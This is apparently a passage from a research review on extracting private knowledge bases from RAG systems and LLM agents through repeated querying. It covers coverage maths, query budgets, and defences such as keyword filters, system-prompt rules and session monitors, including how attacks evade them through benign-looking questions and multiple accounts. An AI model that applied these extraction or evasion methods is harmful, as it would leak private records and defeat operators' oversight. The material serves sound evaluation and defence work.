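On the 200 medical consultation records, an attacker with the descriptions recovered 0.67 records per query with a retrieval window of one item (w = 1), 0.82 at w = 3 and 0.76 at w = 5. In total, the attacker recovered 30 more records with three items than with one, and 12 fewer with five than with three.

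The gap between the one-item and three-item attacks is larger in queries than in records, because each new record takes more queries to find as extraction proceeds. If the one-item attack followed a random-draw curve through its 67%, it would need about 310 queries to reach the 82% that the three-item attack reached in 200. Measured curves usually flatten more than that, so the real number is probably higher.

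Zang and colleagues explain that a window of one item tends to extract evidence from the same record repeatedly. An item copied from a record matches that record well, so a question built on that item alone is likely to fetch the record again. A question built on three items can also match records that contain only some of them, which gives the search more ways to reach new records.

A window of five items has a different problem. According to Zang and colleagues, the agent overlooks some items when a question contains too many. This fits the agent's habit of shortening questions into brief search arguments, since a question with five details gives the model more to drop. They add that some items leave the window before the attack can reuse them. That explanation is less obvious, because a wider window should hold each item for longer. It would make sense if the window moved forward by its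 full width each time, so that each item appeared in only one window, along with four others.

A related test supports the idea that questions can become overloaded. ToolSiphon normally selects five phrases to steer the agent towards the target tool. When Zang and colleagues used seven, average coverage on the same three sources fell only from 71.7% to 69.3%, but the average reconstruction score fell from 75.3% to 62.7%. They say the additional phrases were less relevant and steered questions away from the target knowledge. By comparison, raising w from three to five lowered both averages by five points. Extra tool phrases therefore seem mainly to fill the copy with poor or irrelevant text, while extra evidence items mainly waste queries.

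The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for the window test. If each record had an independent chance of recovery, a coverage figure near 75% would typically vary by about three points by chance. The gap between one and three items is 10 to 15 points in all six comparisons, too large to put down to chance. The gap between three and five items is only two to six points. It has the same direction every time, but the six comparisons share three sources, so they are weaker evidence than six independent tests.

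Zang et al. tried only three window sizes, so retrieving two or four items might work better than three. If they chose three because of this test, ToolSiphon's headline average coverage is slightly inflated, because the three sources in the test are among the six in that average.

### Attacks that use their findings differently

The best window size for ToolSiphon may not suit other attacks. RAGCrawler's questions each concern one subject, so they are as narrow as ToolSiphon's at w = 1, but RAGCrawler avoids much of the repetition because its graph draws on the whole history of the attack. The Pirate attack uses three keywords per question, as ToolSiphon does by default.

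IKEA works mainly from its latest question and answer. Its next keyword has to be far from the question but close to the answer, and Wang and colleagues set the limit on closeness by how well the question and answer matched. If q is the question, y the answer and v a candidate keyword, then v must satisfy

$$s(v, y) \ge \gamma\, s(q, y)$$

where s is semantic similarity and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a question and answer with a similarity of 0.8 would restrict the next keyword to a similarity of at least 0.4 with the answer. If their similarity were 0.4, the limit would fall to 0.2, and IKEA could take a larger step. The reasoning is that an answer far from its question probably lies at the edge of a cluster of records, while a close match suggests many records nearby that are worth exploring in smaller steps.

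No study has tested these methods of reusing findings inside one attack with everything else equal, so differences between the attacks' results cannot show how much the choice of window contributes.

### A deeper search exposes more per query

The best evidence window may also depend on retrieval depth. A deeper search gives the model more records, so an answer can contain more items. A window of three would then leave more of them unused. The retrieval depth of ToolSiphon's target tools is unknown, so the window test cannot show whether three items would still be best at another depth.

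Yao and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on the COVID-19 papers with different numbers of results retrieved per query (k), using Llama-3-8B as the answering model. Within 1,000 queries, coverage was roughly 28% at k = 5, 49.4% at the usual k = 10, and above 60% at k = 20. The table's other columns are calculated from these figures, assuming that every query filled all its retrieval slots.

| Depth (N = 1,000, B = 1,000) | Slots filled | Coverage | Distinct documents | Retrieval efficiency | Documents gained per added rank |
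|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 5,000 | about 28% | about 280 | 0.056 | 56 |
| k = 10 | 10,000 | 49.4% | 494 | 0.049 | 43 |
| k = 20 | 20,000 | above 60% | over 600 | over 0.030 | over 10 |

The ten documents nearest to a question include the five nearest, so retrieving more documents per question never exposes fewer. The added documents are less similar to the question, though, and other questions are more likely to have retrieved them already. For example, two questions about related treatments might share one document when each retrieves five (k = 5), which leaves nine distinct documents out of ten. At k = 20 they might share 12, which leaves 28 distinct documents out of 40. The larger window exposes about three times as many documents, but the share of repeats rises from 10% to 30%.

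Yao and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to this kind of redundancy. Gains would shrink somewhat even if the added documents were random, because fewer documents remain hidden. At k = 5, 72% were hidden. Twice as many random draws would leave 72% of that 72% hidden, or 52%, for 48% coverage. Measured coverage at k = 10 was 49.4%, so the step from 5 to 10 shows no loss beyond this normal slowdown. Doubling again to k = 20 with random draws would have raised coverage to about 74%. The reported figure was "above 60%", which suggests that this step fell well short.

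Doubling the retrieval depth had about the same effect as doubling the number of queries. At k = 10, RAGCrawler needed 1,972 queries to reach 60% of the same collection, which filled 19,720 slots. At k = 20, it passed 60% within 1,000 queries, which filled 20,000. An operator who doubles the depth to improve answers may therefore halve the number of queries an attacker needs, so a fixed query limit protects less of the collection. Tests with a budget of 1,000 queries are also not equivalent at different depths.

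Greater retrieval depth may also raise the level at which an attack saturates, because documents that never rank in the top five for any ordinary question may still rank in the top 20. A test that ends at 1,000 queries cannot distinguish this effect from the attacker reaching the same documents sooner.

The depth test covers one attack on one collection, the hardest of the four for RAGCrawler, with one curve per setting. It measures coverage at retrieval, not what the answers revealed. A model that reads 20 documents and writes an answer of ordinary length probably reveals a smaller share of each document than a model that reads five. If so, the attacker gains less from a deeper search than the table suggests.

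### When the system fetches more than it uses

Some systems retrieve many documents and then discard most of them. In the IKEA tests by Wang and colleagues, a second model, called a reranker, passed only four of the 16 retrieved documents to the answering model, so one answer could reveal content from at most four. An evaluator who logged the initial retrieval would count four times as many documents per query as the answering model saw.

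Wider searching can still change which records reach the model. Yao and colleagues tested multi-query retrieval, in which the system writes three versions of each question, searches with each, and merges the results into one ranking that favours documents that rank high in several lists. The table compares average coverage over their four collections with multi-query retrieval and with the ordinary system.

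| Attack (N = 1,000, k = 10, B = 1,000) | One search per question | Three merged searches |
|---|---|---|
| RAGCrawler | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| IKEA | 46.6% | 46.1% |
| RAG-Thief | 15.2% | 40.8% |

On average, the extra searches made almost no difference to the two attacks that ask ordinary questions, though RAGCrawler gained about five points on the consumer-health documents and lost about five on the patient–doctor dialogues. Yao et al. suggest that merged searches help because they return documents from more varied parts of the collection, but the results support this only for some collections. RAG-Thief gained much more. The rewritten versions of its queries may have lost the open request for copied text, as happened when the system rewrote each question before a single search.

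Retrieval depth also varies widely between studies. Qi and colleagues list settings from earlier work, including 2 records per query for one early attack, 3 for CopyBreak, 4 after reranking for IKEA and 20 for DGEA. A query in the DGEA tests could therefore expose up to ten times as many records as one in the early study, before accounting for differences between the attacks.

### How the operator divides the text

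The yield of a retrieval slot also depends on what counts as a record. An operator may index whole documents, cut the text into passages, or convert it into short statements of fact. Splitting 1,000 documents into five passages each raises N from 1,000 to 5,000, even though the text stays the same. At k = 10, a random draw would then need about five times as many queries for the same coverage. Passages from one document are often about the same thing and tend to be retrieved together, so the actual slowdown could be larger or smaller than fivefold.

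Qi and colleagues compared three ways of indexing the same text, using the medical dialogues and the Enron emails. In the first, each dialogue or email was a record. In the second, they joined the records end to end and cut them into fixed-length chunks, each repeating 20% of its neighbour's text. In the third, they extracted graph triplets, each stating a relation between two things. For example, a sentence about a patient who takes metformin for diabetes might become (patient, takes, metformin) and (metformin, treats, diabetes).

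Counting exposed records would be unfair here, because one dialogue may contain the content of many triplets. They therefore defined a common set of key private facts, $D^*$, and measured how many of these facts the search returned for each token of text it fetched, a token being a word or part of a word:

$$E_{\text{token}} = \frac{\phi\!\left(\bigcup_{t=1}^{B} R_t,\; D^*\right)}{\sum_{t=1}^{B} |R_t|_{\text{token}}}$$

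The numerator is the amount of key private information in everything the search returned over B queries, and the denominator is the total length of the returned text, including repeats.

Qi and colleagues found that fixed-length chunks gave the lowest yield per token for every attack they compared, and that triplets gave a much higher yield than whole records. They present the values only in a chart, so the ordering is more useful than the size of the differences.

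One reason chunks have a low yield is that they overlap, so the system returns some words twice. Suppose a collection has 400,000 tokens and each chunk has 500, with 100 shared with the chunk before it. The collection then has about 1,000 chunks, compared with 800 without overlap. An attack that fetched each chunk once would receive about 500,000 tokens, a fifth of them repeats. If each query returns 10 chunks (k = 10), the attack would need at least 100 queries instead of 80.

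Fixed-length chunks also yield less because their boundaries don't follow the boundaries between records. A chunk may hold the end of one patient's dialogue and the start of another's, which separates a diagnosis from the details that identify the patient. An attacker may need two chunks to obtain one useful fact. Overlap should help attacks that continue from a recovered passage, because the end of one chunk is also the start of the next. CopyBreak works partly this way, but its yield was still lowest with fixed-length chunks.

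Triplets do well on this measure because they drop most of the surrounding prose and keep the private facts. They are therefore a greater concern for an operator worried about personal data than for one worried about copying, since triplets do not preserve the original wording.

A high yield per token does not necessarily mean a high yield per query. A search that returns ten dialogues of 200 tokens each fetches 2,000 tokens, while one that returns ten triplets of ten tokens each fetches 100. The triplets would need 20 times as many private facts per token to expose as much. Systems built on graphs often return a group of linked triplets for each question, which would narrow the gap. The test by Qi and colleagues does not show which index would expose the least to an attacker with a fixed number of queries. That would require counting the distinct private facts recovered from each index after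 the same number of queries, with each index set to the retrieval depth that gives ordinary users good answers.

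## How evaluations set and count a query budget

Two ratios make budgets easier to compare across sources of different sizes. B/N is the number of queries per record, and Bk/N is the number of passes the budget could make over the whole source if no record repeated within a pass.

### The budgets in the main studies

The table gives both ratios for the main studies. For IKEA, k is 4, the number of records that reach the answering model after reranking. The benchmark's budget and depth are the values that best fit its published efficiencies.

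| Test | Queries (B) | Records (N) | Depth (k) | B/N | Passes (Bk/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSiphon, main test | 200 | 200 | not reported | 1 | k |
| ToolSiphon, largest source | 200 | 1,000 | not reported | 0.2 | k/5 |
| RAGCrawler, main test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| RAGCrawler, long runs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| RAGCrawler, larger collections | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
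| IKEA, Pokémon entries | 256 | 1,270 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| IKEA, medical dialogues | 256 | 112,000 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| IKEA, open-domain passages | 256 | 5,330,000 | 4 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Benchmark, Pokémon entries | 200 (inferred) | 1,270 | 3 (inferred) | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Benchmark, Enron emails | 200 (inferred) | 517,000 | 3 (inferred) | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Pirate, fixed budget | 300 rounds, up to 1,200 queries | 1,000 | not given for the main set-up | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.3k to 1.2k |

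The studies rarely explain the size of their query budgets. Yao and colleagues cite fees and secrecy as reasons for a limit and give every attack the same 1,000 queries to keep the comparison even, but these reasons don't explain why they chose 1,000. Zang and colleagues give no reason for 200, and the main text of the IKEA paper gives none for 256. An evaluator could instead base the budget on the service's daily limit, a sum of money, or the number of questions a busy customer sends in a month.

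Each study sets its own query budget, so the same attack may be tested under quite different ones. RAG-Thief had 200 queries in the ToolSiphon tests, 256 in the IKEA tests, and 1,000 and then 5,000 in the RAGCrawler tests. Zang and colleagues adapted MEXTRA, an attack on agent memory, and gave it 200 queries against a database, a document store or a keyword index. A rival attack's weak result may therefore partly reflect a budget or data source it was not designed for.

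Budgets can differ within one paper too. Wang and colleagues measured IKEA's extraction over 256 rounds, with one query per round, but gave it twice as many rounds to gather material for a substitute assistant. After those 512 rounds against a system with input filters, the substitute answered 43% of multiple-choice questions about Pokémon correctly.

### Why equal budgets are not equal tests

Qi and colleagues compared the settings of earlier studies, and two of them show that the same query budget can cover very different shares of a source. The study that introduced DGEA used a sample of 1,000 medical records and retrieved 20 per query (k = 20). In that setting, 200 queries allow four passes over the source, and random draws would find 98% of it. An early study of RAG leakage used about 200,000 medical records with k = 2. There, 200 queries amount to 0.002 passes, so no attack could recover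 more than 0.2% of the records.

Similarly, IKEA's run on open-domain passages had a retrieval efficiency of 0.65 with no defences, so it fetched about 670 distinct passages in 256 queries if each query passed four to the model. That is a good yield for the number of queries, but it covers about one in every 8,000 passages in the collection.

A report needs both ratios because they measure different limits. Passes limit what the search can fetch, while B/N limits what the answers can convey, because an answer of ordinary length has room for the content of only a few records. If an agent's answers never convey more than two records each, copying 10,000 records takes at least 5,000 queries, whether the search fetches five records at a time or 50.

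### Testing larger sources

Zang and colleagues kept ToolSiphon's budget at 200 queries while increasing the source in steps from 200 to 1,000 records. Coverage stayed stable up to 500 records, then fell gradually at 700 and 1,000. They show the coverage values in a chart.

When coverage stays stable as the source grows, each query yields more. The table shows how much more, with coverage rounded to 70%.

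| Records (N) | Queries per record | Records recovered at 70% coverage | New records needed per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 140 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 350 | 1.75 |
| 700 | 0.29 | 490 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 700 | 3.5 |

If ToolSiphon had drawn records at random, its coverage would have dropped from 70% to about 38% when the source grew to 500 records. Zang and colleagues say coverage held steady because a larger source gives the attack more unexplored material, so it uses fewer queries on regions it has already covered. They attribute the later decline to the limit on how much one query can return. The table fits that explanation, since an attack on 1,000 records would need 3.5 new records from every answer to keep its coverage at 70%.

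The result also shows that evaluations with the same B/N can reach different coverage. On 200 records, ToolSiphon was still finding new records when its budget ran out, so its coverage after 80 queries (0.4 per record) must have been lower than its final coverage. On 500 records, 0.4 queries per record gave roughly that final coverage. A name or symptom probably matches more records in a larger sample from the same dataset, so each question would be more likely to return a new one.

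Testing an attack on a small source can understate how much it can extract. No attack can extract more than 200 records from a source of 200, even if the same queries would obtain more from a larger one. An operator who applies a result like "140 records in 200 queries" from such a test to a large collection may underestimate the loss by half or more.

Yao and colleagues also ran RAGCrawler on 2,000 documents, using the consumer-health and patient–doctor collections and 5,000 queries. They report the results only as curves, without counts. The same number of queries per document in the 1,000-document runs is 2,500 queries, by which point RAGCrawler had passed 90% on both collections. If the larger runs ended well below 90%, collection size alone would not explain the difference. The comparison is also imperfect because the larger runs used GPT-4o-mini to write the questions, while the 1,000-document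 runs used a different model.

### Whether a sample can stand in for the full collection

Yao and colleagues checked whether their samples of 1,000 documents resembled the full datasets. Their first check used energy distance, which compares how far sampled documents are from those in the full dataset, on average, with how far documents within each set are from each other. It is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. The four samples scored between 0.028 and 0.035. Randomly relabelling the documents gave scores at least that high more than half the time, so the differences could easily have arisen by chance.

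For the second check, they trained a classifier to tell sampled documents from the rest. They scored it by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The four values were between 0.47 and 0.51, so the classifier did about as well as guessing.

Random samples should pass both tests almost by definition, so a pass mainly rules out an unlucky draw. The tests don't measure density, or how many papers the sample holds on each subject. A sample of 1,000 COVID-19 papers keeps one in 171 from the full dataset. If the full dataset holds 340 papers on a narrow treatment, the sample holds about two, and a question about that treatment that retrieves ten papers fills the other eight slots with papers on neighbouring subjects.

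In the full dataset, the same question would return ten papers on the treatment itself. An attack would probably retrieve fewer repeats at first, as ToolSiphon seems to have done on larger sources. Later it would need questions that separate 340 similar papers, some of which might never rank in the top ten for any question. Small samples may therefore understate both an attack's early yield and the number of queries it would need to reach the last papers.

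Yao and colleagues also removed duplicates, which makes the samples less like real collections. A company's files often contain several versions of the same report, which take up retrieval slots and push other records out of the results.

### What counts as one query

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same source and report different budgets because they count different events. For example, they may differ on whether to count opening questions. RAGCrawler begins with a few broad questions about the topic, and Yao and colleagues count both these and the topic probe toward the budget. IKEA's method for guessing an unknown topic starts by sending the system a probe for each of 20 Wikipedia categories. The paper's main text does not state whether these 20 probes count toward the 256 rounds.

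Uncounted queries matter most when the budget is small. If each query returns 10 random items from a store of 1,000, 20 extra queries raise coverage from 39.5% to 50.5% on a budget of 50 queries, but only from 86.6% to 89.0% on a budget of 200.

Refused queries should count towards the budget, since the attacker has sent them and the operator can see them. In IKEA's results on the Pokémon entries with no defences, 69% of queries received a useful answer, and retrieval efficiency over all queries was 0.61. If the unanswered queries fetched nothing, efficiency over the answered ones was 0.88. An evaluator who replaced refused queries without counting them would therefore report a much stronger attack for the same nominal budget.

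Retries raise a similar problem. The Pirate attack's longest run lasted 9,805 rounds, and with up to four queries per round, it could have used as many as 39,220 queries. Evaluations also need a rule for technical failures. If a request times out after the agent has searched, the model has received the records even though the attacker saw no answer. Counting every message that reached the agent, whatever happened next, avoids disputes over individual cases.

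Each message in a conversation should count as a query. An evaluator who counts 200 conversations of five messages as a budget of 200 has allowed 1,000 queries. A follow-up message can also draw out records that the first answer omitted, because records from the earlier search may still be in the conversation. This needs no new search, so it raises coverage measured from the answers but not coverage at retrieval. A test with follow-ups should report both.

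When an agent searches several times to answer one question, the budget should still count one query, because the attacker sent only one. The number of passes over the source, however, should be calculated from every record in the tool logs. If an agent searches twice per question on average and each search returns five records, 200 queries retrieve 2,000 records. For a source of 200 records, that is ten passes, twice as many as a calculation that assumes one search per query would give.

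Zang and colleagues found that 97.7% of ToolSiphon's queries called only the target tool when the attacker had descriptions of the other tools, and 95.8% did when the attacker had none. These rates do not measure how often the agent called the target tool more than once for the same query.

Evaluations also need a rule for counting the records in the source, N. In the test with membership tiers, Zang and colleagues assigned half of each 200-record source to the lowest tier, 30% to the middle and 20% to the highest, and each account could also see the tiers below its own. The same 200 queries therefore ran against 100, 160 or 200 accessible records, depending on the account. N should include only the records that the attacking account may see, because counting the others makes coverage look low for a reason unrelated to the attack.

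That test also gives some idea of how much additional queries per record increase coverage. Average coverage of the permitted records was 77.7% on the medical consultations, 70.7% on the statutes and 57.5% on the emails, compared with 74%, 69% and 54% without tiers and with the same attacker knowledge. The averages rose by only two to four points, even though two of the three accounts had more queries per accessible record than in the original test.

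A source may also grow during a test. MEXTRA and another attack, ADAM, target an agent's memory, which can include past conversations. If the agent keeps saving conversations during the attack, the attacker's questions become records, and later searches may return them. The evaluator should either freeze the memory or leave the attacker's entries out of both N and the recovered total.

### What a budget costs

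At the $20 per 1,000 requests that Yao and colleagues use, RAGCrawler's runs to 70% coverage cost the following in service fees.

| Collection (N = 1,000, k = 10) | Queries to 70% | Service fees | Fee per document recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient–doctor dialogues | 568 | $11.36 | 1.6 cents |
| Consumer-health documents | 595 | $11.90 | 1.7 cents |
| Computer science papers | 1,163 | $23.26 | 3.3 cents |
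| COVID-19 papers | 4,040 | $80.80 | 11.5 cents |

Running the attacker's own model adds well under $1 per collection, mostly for building the graph. On the COVID-19 papers, the model read 5.6 million tokens to extract entities and relations from the answers and 0.8 million to write the questions. If these counts describe the standard 1,000-query runs, model use for the 4,040 queries would cost about $1.35, still far less than the fees.

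These figures apply more to test collections than to real ones. RAGCrawler needed about four queries per document to reach 70% of the sampled COVID-19 papers. At the same rate, the full dataset of 171,300 papers would take about 692,000 queries and cost about $13,800. This estimate gives only an order of magnitude, because it assumes that the number of queries scales with the size of the collection, which the density of the full dataset makes doubtful. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of $5.1 million and $10 million for building DBpedia and YAGO, two large public knowledge bases, so copying a collection could still cost much less than building one.

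Many services charge a flat subscription, so time rather than money limits the number of queries. At one query a minute, 595 queries take about ten hours, 4,040 take almost three days, and 692,000 take about 16 months. An evaluator who sets a budget by cost should therefore state the price, the billing unit and how fast an account can send queries.

### When one success is enough

Tests of agent hijacking use repeated attempts in a different way. In a hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and tries to make the agent carry them out. Model output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on a later attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

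$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. The test can stop at the first success because the harm, such as a fraudulent payment, has already happened.

The formula for expected coverage has the same form, with a record's chance of retrieval in place of p. Each query is in effect an attempt on every record at once, and coverage is the share of records retrieved at least once. A hijacking test measures when the first success comes, whereas a coverage test continues past that point to measure how successes accumulate.

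An operator worried about personal data may need the hijacking type of test. Suppose ten records in a source of 1,000 contain a patient's details, and each query draws ten records at random. One query has a 9.6% chance of fetching at least one of the ten, and seven queries have a chance of just over half, even though they cover only 7% of the source. A test with a budget of 1,000 queries would be far too long for this question. Because the first exposure comes at a random point, many short runs, each ending at the first exposure, would give a much better estimate than one run.

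Real attempts may not be independent in either hijacking or extraction tests. Hijacking attempts can start afresh each time and run in parallel. In an adaptive extraction attack, each question depends on earlier answers, so the questions must be asked in order and a poor start can affect all the later ones.

### A protocol for a source of 10,000 records

Suppose an operator wants to know how much of a 10,000-record source an ordinary account could copy. The protocol below is one reasonable way to measure this, and its numbers follow from the ratios above.

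The evaluator first defines what counts as a record and confirms that the test account is allowed to see all 10,000. The test should use the deployed system's retrieval depth, say k = 10, and the evaluator should check the tool logs to confirm how many records each question actually fetches. At that depth, no attack can retrieve all the records in fewer than 1,000 queries.

A run of 10,000 queries gives ten passes, the same as RAGCrawler's main test. It also gives the results for every smaller budget, provided the attack does not plan around the total. RAGCrawler changes its scoring weights during a run, so an evaluator should check whether that schedule depends on the run's length.

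| Queries | Passes | Coverage by random draws | Fees at $20 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% | $4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | $20 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 86% | $40 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99% | $100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | $200 |

A pilot on 1,000 randomly chosen records takes a tenth as many queries as the full run. The evaluator runs the attack for 1,000 queries and plots coverage against passes. After the full run, the evaluator can plot both curves on the same axes. If the curves stay close together, later tests of this source can use the sample. If they separate, the sample can stand in for the full source only at budgets up to that point.

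The baseline should use real users' questions, taken from the service's logs if privacy rules allow, or from a public question set on the same subject. It needs the same checkpoints and counting rules as the attack. In the ToolSiphon study, ordinary questions covered 41% of one small source, so an attack's coverage could easily mislead without this comparison. Few services will have 10,000 distinct questions available, so the baseline can stop at 1,000 or 2,000 as long as the report makes that clear.

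Each attack should run at least five times, with a new starting topic or random seed each time. If records had independent chances of recovery, coverage near 75% on a 10,000-record source would vary by less than half a point between runs. Actual runs vary more because each one takes a different path through the source. If runs differ by a standard deviation of five points, the average of five has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and ten runs reduce that to 1.6. A second attack that chooses its questions differently helps show whether low coverage comes from a source that is hard to extract or from a weak attack. Two attacks with five full runs each take 100,000 queries, or $2,000 at the same price.

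Scoring can take more computation than querying. The evaluator can compute coverage at retrieval from the logs after every query, but measuring coverage from the answers requires comparing recovered records with source records. Comparing 200 recovered records with 200 source records involves 40,000 pairs, and 10,000 of each involves 100 million. Scoring the answers only at the five checkpoints keeps this manageable.

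The report should then show the coverage curve of every run, since an average can hide a run that stopped finding records early. It should also give N, k, the number of records fetched, the number of refusals, and the reason each run ended. When some runs miss the coverage target, the median number of queries needed to reach it is a safer summary than the average. Suppose five runs have a target of 70% and a cap of 10,000 queries. Three reach the target after 3,900, 4,600 and 5,200 queries, and the other two are still short of it at the cap. The average of the three successful runs is about 4,570, which leaves out the two runs that did worst. Counting those two as 10,000 gives an average of 6,740, which is only a lower bound. The median is 5,200 however long the two unfinished runs would have taken, so the evaluator can report it with a note that three of five runs reached the target. If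 only two had reached it, the median would be "more than 10,000".

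## Query limits and other defences, and what they do to the curve

An operator can judge a defence by how it changes the coverage curve. Some limit the number of queries an attacker can send, some reduce the number of new records each query yields, and some block access to part of the source. The table applies one defence of each type to the random-draw model, with N = 1,000 and k = 10. A query cap stops the attacker after 100 queries, a yield defence halves the number of records each query returns, and a permission rule hides half the source from the attacker's account.

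| Queries attempted | No defence | Cap of 100 queries | Half the yield | Half the source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 39% | 43% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% | 63% | 49% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 99% | 50% |

If a defence halves the yield of each query, an attacker can make up for it by sending twice as many queries. A query cap works only while the attacker cannot get more queries. If a defence hides half of the private knowledge, that half stays hidden however many queries the attacker sends.

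### What a query cap would leave exposed

RAGCrawler's curves show roughly what caps of 50, 200 and 1,000 queries would have left exposed on 1,000 documents. Yao and colleagues give its coverage after 1,000 queries and the query at which it passed 50%. The figures marked "about" fill the gaps by assuming that the attack progressed like random draws until it reached 50%:

$$C(t) \approx 1 - 0.5^{\,t/Q_{0.5}}$$

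| Collection (N = 1,000, k = 10) | Cap of 50 | Cap of 200 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-health documents | about 16% | 50% | 79.7% |
| Patient–doctor dialogues | about 15% | about 48% | 80.7% |
| Computer science papers | about 7% | about 26% | 66.1% |
| COVID-19 papers | about 3% | about 12% | 49.4% |

Real attacks slow down more than random draws do, so early coverage was probably higher than these estimates. Coverage cannot have passed 50% after 50 queries, because those queries fill only 500 slots.

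On the two easier collections, a cap of 1,000 queries gives little protection, and a cap of 200 still leaves half of the documents exposed. ToolSiphon recovered 82% of its 200 medical consultations with 200 queries, so a small source needs a much lower cap. A cap of 200 protects most of a large source. At k = 10, 200 queries can fetch at most 2,000 of the 171,300 papers in the full COVID-19 dataset, or 1.2%.

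That is reassuring for an operator worried about copying, but much less so for one worried about personal data. In the earlier example with ten sensitive records among 1,000, seven random queries had an even chance of exposing one, and few services could work with a cap below seven.

Most query caps renew, so they limit the speed of an attack. At 50 queries a day, RAGCrawler would take 36 days to reach 90% of the consumer-health documents, and at 200 a day it would take nine. A daily cap gives more protection to contents that lose their value within weeks, as stock research might, than to contents that stay valuable for years.

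### Several accounts, and heavy users

A cap per account limits an attacker only if accounts are hard to get. The attacker stores both RAGCrawler's graph and ToolSiphon's list of items, so an attack could continue from another account without losing any information. Nine accounts with 200 queries each would cover the 1,753 queries that RAGCrawler needed for 90% of the consumer-health documents. A cap on free accounts that need only an email address therefore does very little, while a cap on each paying organisation could do a lot.

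Caps also restrict honest users. A support worker who asks 20 questions a day would use up a monthly allowance of 200 in ten working days. With 200 queries each on the medical consultations, ToolSiphon recovered twice as many records as the MedQA questions did, but a query cap would limit both equally.

An operator could instead limit how many distinct records each account receives. If the limit were 100 of the 200 consultations, an ordinary user could ask more than 500 questions before reaching it, since the MedQA questions recovered about 90 records after 500 queries and 106 after 1,000. ToolSiphon would have reached the limit after about 80 queries if it had followed a random-draw curve.

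Zang and colleagues did not test such a limit, and the comparison has two weaknesses. Their figures count records that appeared in the answers, but an operator would count records the tool returned, which could be many more. An attacker would also still be able to extract half of this small source under the limit.

### Filters that judge one question at a time

Many defences inspect each question and block the suspicious ones. Zang and colleagues tested a keyword filter that blocked words such as "copy", "repeat" and "output", and a rule in the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) to reject requests aimed at extraction. The table shows ToolSiphon's coverage when the attacker had descriptions of the agent's other tools.

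| Source (N = 200, B = 200) | No defence | Keyword filter | System-prompt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations | 82% | 77% | 58% |
| Marketing emails | 59% | 58% | 42% |
| Chinese statutes | 74% | shown only in a chart | 63% |

The keyword filter barely helped because ToolSiphon's questions read like ordinary requests and rarely contain the blocked words. Of the general defences, the system-prompt rule reduced coverage the most. Without the tool descriptions, it cut coverage to 52%, 38% and 59%.

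On a random-draw curve, about 100 undefended queries would extract 58% of the consultations, so the rule roughly halved the attacker's effective query budget. If the rule only slows the attack, the attacker would need about 400 queries to get back to 82% coverage, and probably more on a real curve. If the rule also makes some records unobtainable, no number of queries would be enough.

Zang and colleagues used a similar rule when they built private agents on three commercial platforms, GPTs, Coze and Dify, and attacked each with 200 queries. The rule also required concise answers and forbade the agent to reveal full source content. ToolSiphon still worked on all three, though less well on GPTs for some sources. Concise answers give honest users less detail, and the tests did not measure this effect.

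A language model can judge the intent of a question better than a keyword filter can. In the ToolSiphon tests, a GPT-5.1 detector reduced coverage more than the keyword filter did, but it did not stop the attack. When Yao and colleagues ran a language-model detector on RAGCrawler's queries, it flagged only 1.07% of them, so acting on those flags would block about 11 queries out of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues combined intent detection, a keyword filter and a defensive instruction, which together blocked every query from three attacks that use open requests for stored text (RAG-Thief, DGEA and Pirate). IKEA's retrieval efficiency hardly changed on the medical dialogues (0.87 without the defences, 0.88 with them) and fell from 0.61 to 0.56 on the Pokémon entries.

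The filters also made answers worse for honest users. On the Pokémon entries, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.94 to 0.92, and the similarity of written answers to the correct ones fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The similarity score fell by a larger proportion than IKEA's efficiency did, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

Filters that check each message separately work against attacks that can be recognised from a single message. But an attacker might ask a support portal how to fix a storage fault, and later how to fix a replication fault. A customer with either fault would ask the same thing, perhaps in the same words, so any rule strict enough to block the attacker's question would block the customer's too. The attacker can be distinguished by the full set of questions, which covers every fault on the portal and seldom returns to one already answered, but a filter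 that sees one message at a time can't detect that pattern.

### Watching a whole session

Monitoring a whole session or an account's whole history could reveal the pattern. It also changes the type of defence, because suspending an account cuts off all its remaining queries.

Wang and colleagues trained a detector on query sequences from three attacks and from people using RAG systems. It identified RAG-Thief and DGEA perfectly, but its area under the ROC curve for IKEA was only 0.76. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary users, it caught 3% of IKEA's activity, and at 10% it caught 24%. A second detector, which looks for shifts in meaning, had an area of 0.75 for IKEA and caught 0% and 11% at the same two settings.

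Those rates are too low for a real service. Suppose 10,000 ordinary users and ten IKEA attackers use an agent. If the rates apply to accounts, the first detector's stricter setting would flag about 100 ordinary users and probably miss all ten attackers. The looser setting would flag about 1,000 ordinary users and catch two or three attackers. The detector's training set included IKEA data, so an unfamiliar attack with similar questions might be even harder to detect.

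Weak signals from single questions might still add up over a session. If a detector has an independent 1.07% chance of flagging each of an attacker's queries, it has an 88% chance of flagging at least one of the first 200. Its usefulness depends on how often it also flags ordinary questions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per question, 18% of ordinary users would have at least one flag after 200 questions. At 1%, 87% would, and a flag would barely help distinguish attackers from ordinary users.

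A monitor could also track how quickly an account reaches new records. On the medical consultations, ToolSiphon reached new records at twice the rate of the MedQA questions over the first 200 queries, and the MedQA rate then dropped sharply. Users and attackers become easier to tell apart as a session gets longer, but a monitor that needs 200 queries to decide would have let ToolSiphon take 82% of this source.

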